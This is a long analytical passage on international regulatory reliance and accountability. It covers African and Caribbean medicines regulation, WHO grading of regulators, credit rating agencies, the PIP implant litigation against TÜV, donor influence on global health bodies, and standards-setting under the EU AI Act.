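Some states are too small to do even a modest share of joint assessment. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* estimates that 18 million people in the Americas, mostly in small Caribbean countries, live with rudimentary medicines regulation or none. Some manufacturers also never apply to sell in small states because sales there would be low.

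The Caribbean Regulatory System, which began work in 2016, serves 15 states with a combined population of 17 million. It is part of the Caribbean Public Health Agency in Trinidad and Tobago. Its staff check applications for medicines that WHO or a trusted foreign regulator has already approved, confirm that the product is the same as the approved one, and recommend it to the member states, without repeating the full scientific assessment. Under this approach, called reliance, a regulator uses another's assessment but makes its own legal decision.

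The Caribbean Regulatory System ran for years with one full-time technical officer and one or two part-timers. According to *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process*, it later had enough money to hire two full-time staff. A Gates Foundation grant pays for the unit, which has begun charging companies fees and hopes to support itself.

A unit this small can serve 15 countries only because other regulators have already done the expensive work, and one resignation could halve its staff. It cannot make companies apply, but it can offer them a single recommendation covering a market of 17 million people, which is a better commercial prospect than an island of 100,000.

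### A model law that states can edit

Reliance also needs a basis in national law. If a country's medicines act obliges the regulator to evaluate every product itself, an official who registers a drug on the strength of a joint report may be breaking the law. The African Union (AU) tried to solve this with its Model Law on Medical Products Regulation, a text that parliaments can copy into their own legislation.

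The Model Law provides for a national regulator with its own powers and income. It requires companies to register medicines before selling them, and covers licences for manufacturers and importers, clinical trials, inspections, recalls and penalties. It also allows regulators to cooperate and rely on each other's work. AU heads of state endorsed it in January 2016, but according to *Establishment of the African Medicines Agency* it is deliberately non-prescriptive, so a parliament may adopt the chapters on inspection and leave out the clause on reliance.

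States were slow to write the law into national legislation. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 review that found five countries had adopted the law in full and 13 were in the process. Together these were 18 of the AU's 55 members after more than three years. The article also reports that in mid-2025, 31 national regulators had legislation allowing them to delegate some functions to the new continental agency. Elsewhere, it says that only some of the 31 states that had ratified the agency's treaty had passed such provisions. The second statement is more plausible, as the first figure may repeat the number of ratifications.

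Ismail and colleagues blame the delay partly on concern about sovereignty. Some regulators were reluctant to hand over authority because of institutional habit, unclear law and uncertainty about who would answer to the public. A health minister whose country registers a harmful drug would rather say that national officials checked it than that a committee abroad did.

Regulators earn fees from reviewing applications, and African states have not agreed on what to charge for an approval that relies on someone else's review. A regulator that expects to lose income by relying on others' reviews has a reason to leave its law unchanged.

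### The African Medicines Agency

The AU created the African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, in response to the patchwork of regional schemes. Its treaty dates from February 2019 and took effect in November 2021, after 15 states had ratified it. In June 2025 the agency appointed its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, who previously ran Ghana's medicines regulator. It formally took over the AU's older harmonisation programme in January 2026.

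The agency can assess a medicine and list it at continental level, but each state decides whether to authorise it. The treaty binds its members to cooperate and share information, but a state can meet those duties without registering any listed product. Darko wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that ending separate routes to each market did not mean replacing national regulators or removing sovereignty. According to Ismail and colleagues, that reassurance was critical to winning ratifications.

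Health ministers from the ratifying states form the agency's highest body and control its policy and budget. The treaty provides for a governing board beneath them, with the heads of five national regulators, one from each AU region, and four other public representatives. Drug companies and patients have no seats, which limits industry's influence at board level but also gives patients less formal say than they have at the Global Fund.

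#### Who has joined?

In October 2026, Nigeria became the 34th African Union member state to ratify the African Medicines Agency treaty (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*). Nigeria is Africa's most populous country and one of its largest drug markets, so its accession matters more than most. Mojisola Adeyeye, the head of Nigeria's regulator, said that ratification now had to lead to practical cooperation.

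South Africa, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola, Sudan and Mozambique were not among the 31 states that had ratified by the end of 2025. Only two states besides Nigeria joined in the following ten months, so at least three of these five remained outside. Countries can take part in technical work without ratifying. South Africa's regulator, for example, hosted the electronic system through which companies submitted documents for the agency's pilot, but South African ministers had no vote on the agency's budget.

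#### What the pilot showed

The older harmonisation programme tested continental assessment between November 2023 and October 2025. It received 64 expressions of interest from 18 manufacturers and shortlisted 24 medicines, then removed three that did not meet the terms. Seventy-eight assessors and 72 inspectors from member states examined the other 21, listing 12 and rejecting two. Ismail and colleagues say the programme deferred the remaining seven to the agency's next phase, while EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* counts them as withdrawn.

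Listing took between 194 and 208 days, just within the 210-day target, which is also how long the EMA's committee has to give an opinion. That is a good result for assessors who had never worked together on this scale, though the products were generics chosen by the organisers.

Some countries then moved quickly. Côte d'Ivoire reportedly approved one product within two working days, Tanzania within 10, Ghana within 21 and Zambia within 28. These are selected examples from an article by Darko and others involved in the programme. They acknowledge that many regulators went back to full national reviews because nobody had settled what should happen after a listing, such as whether a company must still send samples. As in East Africa, the joint stage of the pilot was fairly quick but the national stage was unpredictable.

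#### Who pays?

The African Medicines Agency planned to spend $7.57 million on a core staff of 43 over eight months of 2025, and to add another 150 staff by 2030. Each member state must make a seed contribution of $100,000, and Seychelles has promised double, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*. If all 34 members paid the basic amount, they would raise $3.4 million, less than half of the eight-month staff budget. Members are also due to pay regular contributions, and the agency plans to charge companies for assessments and inspections later.

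For now, the African agency relies heavily on outside money. The Gates Foundation committed about $4.5 million to safety monitoring in June 2026 and nearly $3 million to market surveillance in July, together more than twice the total seed contributions. The foundation also co-funded the pilot, and has paid for part of the work at Gavi and in the Caribbean. The European Commission has given the EMA €10 million to help set up the African agency, under an agreement that runs to January 2029.

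Darko wants the agency to be financially self-reliant by 2030. Until then, its donors can influence which tasks it builds first, even if they never comment on a medicine. The two Gates grants pay for work African states badly need, and there is no evidence that they have influenced a decision. The agency's independence will be better tested when a donor refuses to fund something the ministers want.

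#### Progress by late 2026

At its first annual gathering, in Kigali in October 2026, the agency inaugurated seven expert committees. It also opened two centres, one to coordinate training for national regulators and the other to help local manufacturers prepare for regulation, according to allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026). It had signed a cooperation agreement with WHO in May. Most of this is preparation. The 12 listed medicines came from the pilot, and the agency's own committees had only just begun work.

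### How WHO grades regulators

Before one regulator relies on another, it needs to know whether the other is competent. WHO's benchmarking tool measures a national regulatory system against a common set of indicators and assigns it one of four maturity levels. The counts below come from WHO's 2025 progress report and cover the 47 countries in its African region, which excludes Egypt and a few other African Union members.

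| Level | What it means | African regulators, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist | 37 |
| 2 | The system partly performs essential functions | 1 |
| 3 | The system is stable, well functioning and integrated | 7 |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving | 0 |
| No data | | 2 |

The seven countries at level 3 were Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. There were eight by the end of 2025, according to Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt new medical regulatory strategy*. The eighth appears to be Ethiopia, which had been the only country at level 2. WHO had formally assessed only 15 of the region's regulators by the time of its report, while 45 had assessed themselves.

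WHO grants a second, more demanding status, "WHO-listed authority", to regulators that pass both the benchmarking and an evaluation of how they perform in practice (WHO, 2025). This status replaces the older label of "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on a regulator's ties to ICH, a body that develops drug guidelines. WHO had listed 39 agencies by August 2025, when it added those of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

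A public grade helps a weak regulator rely on another regulator's work. An office with 33 staff cannot audit the American or Japanese system before trusting its reports, so WHO does this once for everyone. A medicines act can refer to "WHO-listed authorities" instead of naming foreign countries, which avoids a political argument over which ones deserve trust. An official who relies on a listed authority can also defend that choice if a parliament or court later questions it. HealthAI, which works with national regulators of medical AI, uses a similar approach.

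WHO's grades for regulators can mislead too. They rate a country's whole regulatory system, but a regulator relying on another country's regulator uses its decision about one product, and a good regulator can make a bad decision. WHO also trains the regulators it grades, so when grades rise, it is partly judging its own work. Between 2018 and 2024 it supported the training of at least 673 staff from 39 African countries.

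The first list for medical devices, dated 1 July 2026, shows that the meaning of a grade depends on how it was awarded. WHO (2026) named 12 authorities, among them the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU's device network and the regulators of Brazil, China, Japan and Russia. None is African. WHO compiled this transitional list from the authorities it already recognised in its own product checks and from membership of the management committee of an international forum of device regulators. Until WHO carries out its planned performance evaluations, the list mainly identifies established regulators, much as the old label did for medicines. Each regulator or buyer decides whether to use the list, and WHO accepts no liability for the result.

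Another WHO scheme shares assessments rather than just grades. When WHO has approved a diagnostic test, it can give its reports to national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. According to WHO figures from around the start of 2025, 41 regulators had joined and the latest 38 registrations had taken an average of 71 days. Diagnostic tests are not medicines, but the result suggests that a complete report and an agreed deadline can shorten the national stage, which has delayed the East African scheme.

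### Does reliance make poorer states rule-takers?

Critics fear that reliance leaves poorer states applying judgements that richer states made for themselves. A European regulator asks whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for European patients, who may have different diseases, access to other treatments and reliable refrigeration. *How to Ensure Africans Benefit from Fruits of Medical Innovation* (Davis, 2026) reports an example Darko gave at a conference in November 2026 of some COVID-19 vaccines that were unusable in Africa because they needed extremely cold storage. Approval in a rich country had established that those vaccines worked, but not that a rural clinic could store them.

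The technical rules also come from outside the region. East African regulators ask for applications in a format based on ICH guidelines, which drug companies help to draft. IFPMA, the industry's international federation, wants African regulators to apply such standards consistently (*76th WHO Regional Committee for Africa*, 2026). Its members benefit when they can use one set of documents in every market. African patients may benefit too, but African regulators had little part in writing the original rules.

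Pooling work within Africa reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ismail and colleagues warn that stronger regulators tend to lead assessments while weaker ones observe or rely on the outcome, which could widen the gap between them. In Latin America and the Caribbean, *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* found that seven of 20 regulators did not accept reliance, including those of Brazil, Bolivia and Honduras. Brazil, which has a large regulator, has since opened a reliance route.

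The case for reliance is strongest where staff are scarce. A New Times editorial republished by allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026), argued that countries waste expertise by assessing the same products repeatedly. But each country still has to check the medicines in its own market, because a foreign approval does not protect against fakes sold there. Only 25 of the region's 47 countries regularly check all types of medical products on sale. In WHO's 2019–2020 quality surveys, laboratories fully tested 437 samples of antibiotics and malaria drugs and found problems with 190. They tested only some of the 1,700 samples collected, so the share for all medicines on sale may be quite different.

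It is unproven whether relying on other regulators moves staff to inspections and sample testing. Researchers could compare how many inspections and sample tests a regulator carried out before and after it began to rely on others. If the numbers stay flat, the saved time has gone to other work, or the finance ministry has cut the posts.

The objection is also stronger for some products than for others. For a generic, the main question is whether it matches the original, and the answer rarely depends on where the patient lives, so a regulator gives up little by relying on a competent one abroad. A new vaccine or a drug for a tropical disease needs local judgement, and African regulators have shown that they can provide it. Ghana's regulator, then led by Darko, was able to approve the R21 malaria vaccine in April 2023, six months before WHO recommended it, because it had its own assessors.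 Joint assessment gives a small regulator's staff practice in making such judgements that they would not get from simply accepting a foreign approval.

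## Why do some intermediaries escape control?

Credit rating agencies are private firms that grade how likely a company, a government or a bundle of loans is to repay its debts. Financial regulators found it hard to do without them, even after the agencies' mistakes had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, whereas a government can much more easily ignore advice it dislikes from a regional medicines body. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) uses the rating agencies to explain how regulators can hand a task to an intermediary and then struggle to take it back.

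### How regulators came to depend on credit ratings

Suppose a regulator wants banks that hold riskier bonds to keep more money in reserve. It would have to judge the risk of thousands of bonds and update its judgements as markets moved, and few regulators have the staff to do that. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which together have about 95% of the ratings market, already publish letter grades for bonds, so the regulator can write those grades into its rule.

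US regulators began using credit ratings in their rules in the 1930s and did so far more from the 1970s, as money moved more freely across borders. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about 50 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations referred to ratings. That year's Basel II accord, an international agreement on bank capital, also relied on them, although large banks won the right to apply to use their own risk models instead.

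Kruck argues that an intermediary is harder to control the more power of its own it had at the start, the more authority regulators transfer to it, and the longer they rely on it. These conditions reinforce one another. He imagines regulators giving credit rating agencies ten units of power, which the agencies use over 25 years to gain a hundred more from investors and borrowers. Taking back the original ten then makes little difference. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such power.

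Some intermediaries escape control partly because regulators depend on them. A regulator depends heavily on an intermediary if it needs the service and cannot get it elsewhere. US regulators never built up their own ability to assess credit risk because credit ratings were cheap and available, so it became harder every year to stop using them.

Habit also helps some intermediaries escape control. Official use of ratings suggested to investors that the ratings were safe to rely on, and each investor then used them partly because others did. One senior banker said of Moody's and S&P that "the market doesn't accept it if you don't go to both of them".

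Credit rating agencies had a financial reason to be lenient. Since the 1970s, borrowers have paid for their own ratings, and these fees make up 80–95% of the agencies' revenue. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high grades to complex securities built from risky mortgages. More competition might not have helped, because a borrower with more agencies to choose from can look for the most generous one.

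### Taking ratings out of the rules

In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, removed ratings from some of its rules. No other federal agency followed at first. Congress then passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave every federal agency one year to find its references to ratings and replace them.

The agencies missed the deadline because each alternative had a serious drawback:

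- **Treat all bonds of one type alike.** An earlier international rule had done roughly this, and banks responded by buying the riskiest bonds in each category.
- **Use market prices.** Prices fall in a panic, so the rule would tighten just when banks were weakest.
- **Let banks grade their own bonds.** Small banks lack the skill, and any bank has a reason to grade itself kindly.
- **Set up a public rating agency.** It would be expensive, and investors might doubt its independence when it graded its own government.

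Kruck reports that by the end of 2016 regulators had carried out only a minority of the Act's requirements on ratings. The EU cited the American difficulties when it chose to move slowly in 2013.

Both governments also tightened supervision, which the political scientist Timothy Sinclair describes as a shift from self-regulation to mandatory oversight by the SEC in the United States and the European Securities and Markets Authority in the EU. Kruck thinks this may have strengthened the big agencies, since new rules make it harder for rivals to enter the market and reassure investors that the agencies are supervised. Borrowers still pay for ratings. Moody's revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015. In 2017 it agreed to pay about $864 million to settle US claims over its pre-crisis ratings, less than its profit for 2015.

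Kruck's account may be too pessimistic about removing credit ratings from regulation. In 2013, US bank regulators replaced ratings in their main capital rules with a formula for securitised debt and the OECD's risk scores for foreign governments. The process was very slow, though, and the SEC was still removing references to ratings in 2023, 13 years after the Dodd-Frank Act required it.

It is harder to tell whether official use of ratings made the agencies powerful in the first place. Investors might have relied on them anyway because they find ratings convenient, and Kruck accepts that this private demand was already strong. He notes that regulators in Germany and France needed ratings less than American regulators did. If borrowers there depend on the agencies as much as American borrowers do, official endorsement probably matters less than he suggests.

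Regulators choose strong intermediaries because they need their skills, but that strength makes the intermediaries hard to discipline later. Discipline is easier when there are substitutes. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its clients could move to four other large firms.

### The auditor and the breast implants

In the EU, a public agency assesses medicines, but private companies check most medical devices that need an outside assessment. These companies are notified bodies, organizations that an EU state authorises to check products against EU law. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body.

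Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, whose French subsidiary supplied most of the auditors. Under the EU's 1993 directive, TÜV had to approve the factory's quality system and inspect it periodically. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to examine the design file, which named the medical silicone gel that PIP would use. The directive allowed TÜV to visit unannounced and ask for tests, but did not explicitly require either.

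From late 2002 PIP filled many of its implants with a gel it made itself from industrial silicone. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports 13 TÜV inspections between October 1997 and January 2010. According to Prescrire, the fraud came to light only in 2010, when the French medicines agency inspected the company. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. About 30,000 French women were affected, and more than 18,000 had their implants removed.

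PIP staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial gel and its paperwork, but they did not hide how little approved gel they were buying. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), noted that the auditors checked raw materials by reading order forms, and that from 2002 those orders were too small for the number of implants PIP made. In 2004, the year TÜV examined the design file, PIP bought none of the approved gel.

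The auditors also found repeated faults in sterilisation and in how PIP handled complaints, but they played these down in their reports and recommended keeping the certificate. The court described a growing closeness between the French subsidiary and PIP, in which the subsidiary handled the commercial relationship and set the notified body's fees.

TÜV has a reasonable defence on several points. It argued in court that PIP bought several other gels from the same supplier, so an auditor would have had to separate one product from the rest and adjust for existing stock. It also cited an official French report finding that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as its competitors' from 2002 to 2007. Criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud. The public regulator, which PIP had not hired, did not discover the fraud until 2010 either.

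The evidence shows that the auditors were too close to their client and did not follow up obvious warnings. It does not prove that the fees made them lenient. Proving that would require a comparison with TÜV's less valuable clients.

### Who pays when an auditor fails?

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body must do. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps if there were signs that a device might break the rules.

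The court agreed that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. But it left national law to decide whether patients could claim compensation from a notified body that failed in its duties.

Claimants against TÜV Rheinland lost every case in Germany. The company's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

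A French commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. It reasoned that TÜV's subsidiary should have investigated further because it said it had checked the raw material records, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019).

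Three appeal courts then gave three answers in 2021:

| Appeal court | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles, January | TÜV did not breach its duty of care | No compensation |
| Aix-en-Provence, February | TÜV should have compared gel purchases with production | €3,000 each, as a first payment, for 13,456 women |
| Paris, May | TÜV should have acted from September 2006 | Compensation for some claimants, and none for women who had received implants earlier |

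In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld payments totalling about €40 million. It rejected another 6,205 claimants because their documents did not show that they had the certified model. In 2023 the same court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

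In May 2023 the Cour de cassation rejected TÜV's main arguments against the Paris judgment but found the judgment inconsistent on dates, since the missing gel orders were already a warning before September 2006. In a companion ruling, it faulted an appeal court for dating the consequences of TÜV's failings too early, from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. The open questions went to the Lyon appeal court. TÜV or the claimants can challenge that court's decisions again, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant* (2023).

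The Paris case also covered women in countries such as Venezuela and Colombia. The Cour de cassation agreed that they could claim because the European safety mark had given them confidence in the implants too. Relying on another country's checks therefore spread the damage when those checks failed.

The EU tightened its rules in the meantime. A 2013 Commission recommendation introduced regular surprise audits, and a 2017 regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made them compulsory at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought matches the number of products it made, a comparison nobody made at PIP. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

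Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and stricter rules made qualified ones scarce. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for recertifying many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because the certifiers could not finish the work in time. Kruck's argument applies to certifiers as a group, because the EU could manage without TÜV but has no public inspectors ready to replace all the private ones.

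### Donors as principals

Gavi and the Global Fund seem to have the opposite problem, since large donors can control them fairly closely. Chelsea Clinton and Devi Sridhar examine this in *Governing Global Health* (2017) and a related article in The Lancet, where they treat WHO, the World Bank, Gavi and the Global Fund as agents whose principals are the governments and foundations that fund them.

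WHO and the World Bank date from the 1940s and have broad mandates and nearly universal membership. Gavi and the Global Fund are newer and narrower, and justify themselves mainly by their results. Clinton and Sridhar found that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation had a disproportionate role in financing three of the four. They also found that donors were moving from general, long-term funding towards funding that donors could direct and monitor closely.

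WHO's assembly of member states approves its budget, but by the mid-2010s about four-fifths of WHO's money came from voluntary contributions, most of them tied to particular purposes. A donor that wants more work on one disease can pay for it without persuading the assembly. As a result, some member states have gained some of the control over WHO that the members used to exercise collectively.

Funding data alone cannot show that donors changed WHO's priorities, because donors may have paid for work WHO would have done anyway. Other research makes some influence likely. David Stuckler and colleagues reported in 2008 that WHO's voluntary funds favoured infectious diseases more heavily than its regular budget did. In 2022 member states agreed to raise their compulsory dues in stages to cover half of WHO's core budget by about 2030. The United States, which paid the largest share of those dues,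 gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO.

### Five meanings of accountability

Demands for more accountability do not always help, because people mean different things by the word. Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, separated five meanings in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005):

| Meaning | Question |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the organization reveal how it performed? |
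| Liability | Does it face consequences for its performance? |
| Controllability | Does it do what its principal wants? |
| Responsibility | Does it follow the rules? |
| Responsiveness | Does it meet the needs of the people it serves? |

Koppell argued that an organization that tries to satisfy all five kinds of accountability can end up satisfying none, a condition he called "multiple accountabilities disorder". His example was ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names. It worked under an agreement with the US government, which expected some control, while internet users around the world expected it to respond to them. ICANN let users elect five directors in 2000 and abolished those elections two years later.

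An organization can survive the disorder. ICANN kept the domain name system running, and the US government gave up its oversight in 2016. Koppell's argument is still in tension with Guston's view that having two principals makes an organization more stable. The two are compatible if stability depends on whether the principals judge by the same standard. The European Commission and the member states both ask whether the EMA's science is sound. In contrast, donors to the Global Fund want no money stolen, while patients want no treatment interrupted, and freezing a grant protects the money but disrupts treatment.

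### Six cases compared

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints or hires | Who can overrule | Who can leave | Known failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi | Donors; countries pay part | Donors, recipients and partners share the board | The board; a large donor by withholding money | Donors; countries that can afford vaccines alone | Passive on prices in its first decade | Purchase guarantees |
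| Global Fund | Donors, every three years | Donor and recipient groups choose board members | Either group can block the board | Donors; few recipients can afford to | Fraud in grants, exposed in 2010–2011 | New risk and ethics offices |
| EMA | Mostly company fees | Member states name the committee members | The Commission with member states; EU courts | Almost nobody, for the newest drugs | Conflicts of interest | Stricter rules, published trial data |
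| Regional medicines bodies | Mostly donors; some fees | Member states | Each state, for its own market | States and companies, through national routes | Long waits for national approval | Model law, African Medicines Agency |
| Credit rating agencies | Borrowers | Borrowers, among recognised agencies | Nobody can change a rating; regulators can penalise an agency | Borrowers can switch; regulators have few substitutes | Inflated ratings before 2008 | Registration and supervision |
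| TÜV Rheinland (PIP) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, among authorised bodies | National regulators | The manufacturer can switch | Missed the implant fraud | Surprise audits, material checks |

Kruck's theory fits the rating agencies best. They were strong before regulators used them, they received broad authority, and they kept it for decades. The theory explains little about TÜV's failure at PIP, where the auditors' closeness to their client and their habit of announcing visits matter more.

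Clinton and Sridhar's explanation fits Gavi's promises on thimerosal, which followed a threat to its funding. It also partly fits the Global Fund's 2011 crisis, but Koppell's distinctions between types of accountability help explain that case further, because the Fund's transparency led to liability at the expense of responsiveness to patients.

Theories that start with who pays have trouble explaining the EMA. It relies on industry fees about as heavily as the rating agencies rely on borrowers, with little measured effect on its decisions. One likely reason is that a company with a new cancer drug cannot take it to a rival agency, whereas borrowers and device makers could go elsewhere. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that regulators should worry less about industry fees than about letting companies choose who judges them.

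None of the theories fits the regional medicines bodies, which have never had enough power to escape anyone's control. COVAX does not fit them well either, since closer control of Gavi's managers would not have lifted export restrictions or produced more doses.

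## How do Europe's standards bodies and certifiers give the EU AI Act its detail?

The EU's AI Act uses the same method as the medical device rules in the PIP case. Legislators set broad requirements, standards bodies write the technical detail, and manufacturers or private certifiers check products before sale. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act adopted this method from product safety law, while other recent EU digital laws did not. The method dates from 1985 and suits questions such as whether a toy's paint is toxic. Standards for AI must also protect fundamental rights, which are much harder to measure.

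Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the AI standards. Their members are national standards organizations, such as DIN in Germany and SFS in Finland. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, to which the national organizations appoint experts.

### One duty, from the law to the company

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so Article 9 requires the company to manage risks throughout the product's life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the software. It must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

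In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to fill such gaps, and it revised the request in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the request covers, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

JTC 21 began work on the risk management standard in April 2024 and had a draft, prEN 18228, ready for comment in May 2026. National standards bodies then ran public enquiries. Finland's lasted from 10 May to 9 July (SFS, 2026) and Germany's from 11 September to 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). People can comment without belonging to their national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

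The draft sets out a process for finding, estimating and controlling risks. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify a level, according to DIN's project page for *AI Risk Management*. The seller of the hiring software would therefore decide how much more often it may wrongly reject women than men, record that limit and test against it, though discrimination law would still apply.

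There is a reasonable case for letting each company set its own limit, because no single number would suit hiring software, exam monitoring and the control of a power grid, and a technical committee has a weak claim to decide how much unfairness people should tolerate. But companies have a commercial interest in lenient limits. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards also calls for text that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, so its reviewers will have to decide whether limits set by companies meet that test.

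If the Commission approves the finished standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that any system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" puts the burden of proof on the authority. Companies may ignore the standard and interpret the Act for themselves, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out, but then they do not get the presumption.

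Who checks the system before sale depends on its type.

| High-risk system | Example | Who checks it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | Hiring software | The company itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | Face recognition | The company, if it fully applies approved standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | Some medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

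No outsider checks hiring software before sale, whether or not the company follows a standard. Notified bodies, the outside certifiers, mainly check biometric systems and products such as medical devices. A maker of face recognition software can avoid hiring one by following approved standards in full, so delays in the standards increase demand for certifiers.

After the software is sold, a national market surveillance authority can examine it, for example if rejected applicants complain. The authority can demand the company's risk records, test the software and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

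If the company followed an approved standard, the authority would have to show that the software breaks the Act anyway or that the standard itself is inadequate. That requires staff who understand both the software and the standard, and many of the new national offices may lack such staff. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to an approved standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its reference.

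### Which international standards did Europe accept?

ISO and IEC had already published AI standards, and CEN can adopt ISO texts as European ones. The AI Standards Hub page for *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* includes two that Europe adopted, a framework for describing machine learning systems (ISO/IEC 23053) and a technical report on bias (ISO/IEC TR 24027). The report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not directly address fairness. JTC 21 is also writing its own standard on managing bias.

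According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), JTC 21 declined in 2024 to develop standards jointly with ISO and IEC on two of the Act's central topics, risk management and trustworthiness, because of "the specificities of the European context".

The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Anthropic and other companies already use this standard to manage AI within their organizations. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by risk and in the purpose of the management system.

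ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Unfair rejections by hiring software may pose little risk to the seller's objectives but a serious risk to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by having organizations assess their effects on people, but a company could still meet that standard and fall short of the Act's requirements.

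### What is finished, and what is late?

Only one standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has an approved reference. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that sells hiring software can use the standard to show that it has a proper quality management system, but not that it meets the separate duty on risk management.

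CEN and CENELEC missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025 they agreed that they could publish a standard without a final vote if the public enquiry on the draft is positive.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. But the committee will deal with comments from such an enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore identify a flaw in a draft, and the flawed version could still gain legal effect before the committee addresses it.

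The EU also gave companies more time to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for most listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for listed uses were due to apply.

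Even the new dates leave little time. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to an approved reference. If the risk management standard takes as long, its reference will appear between May and September 2027, depending on whether one counts from the Finnish or the German enquiry. Companies would then have three to seven months to apply it. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards fail, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

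Only a state's notifying authority can designate a certifier as a notified body, and many states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming that authority. The European Parliament briefing lists missing standards and the setting up of national governance among the problems that the 2026 amendment addresses.

### Who writes the standards?

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that about 55% worked for companies or consultancies. That July, the group complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting.

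The European Commission responded with a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. Both results may be accurate, because a freelance consultant can count as a consultancy in one and as independent in the other. The survey's results also depend on who chose to answer.

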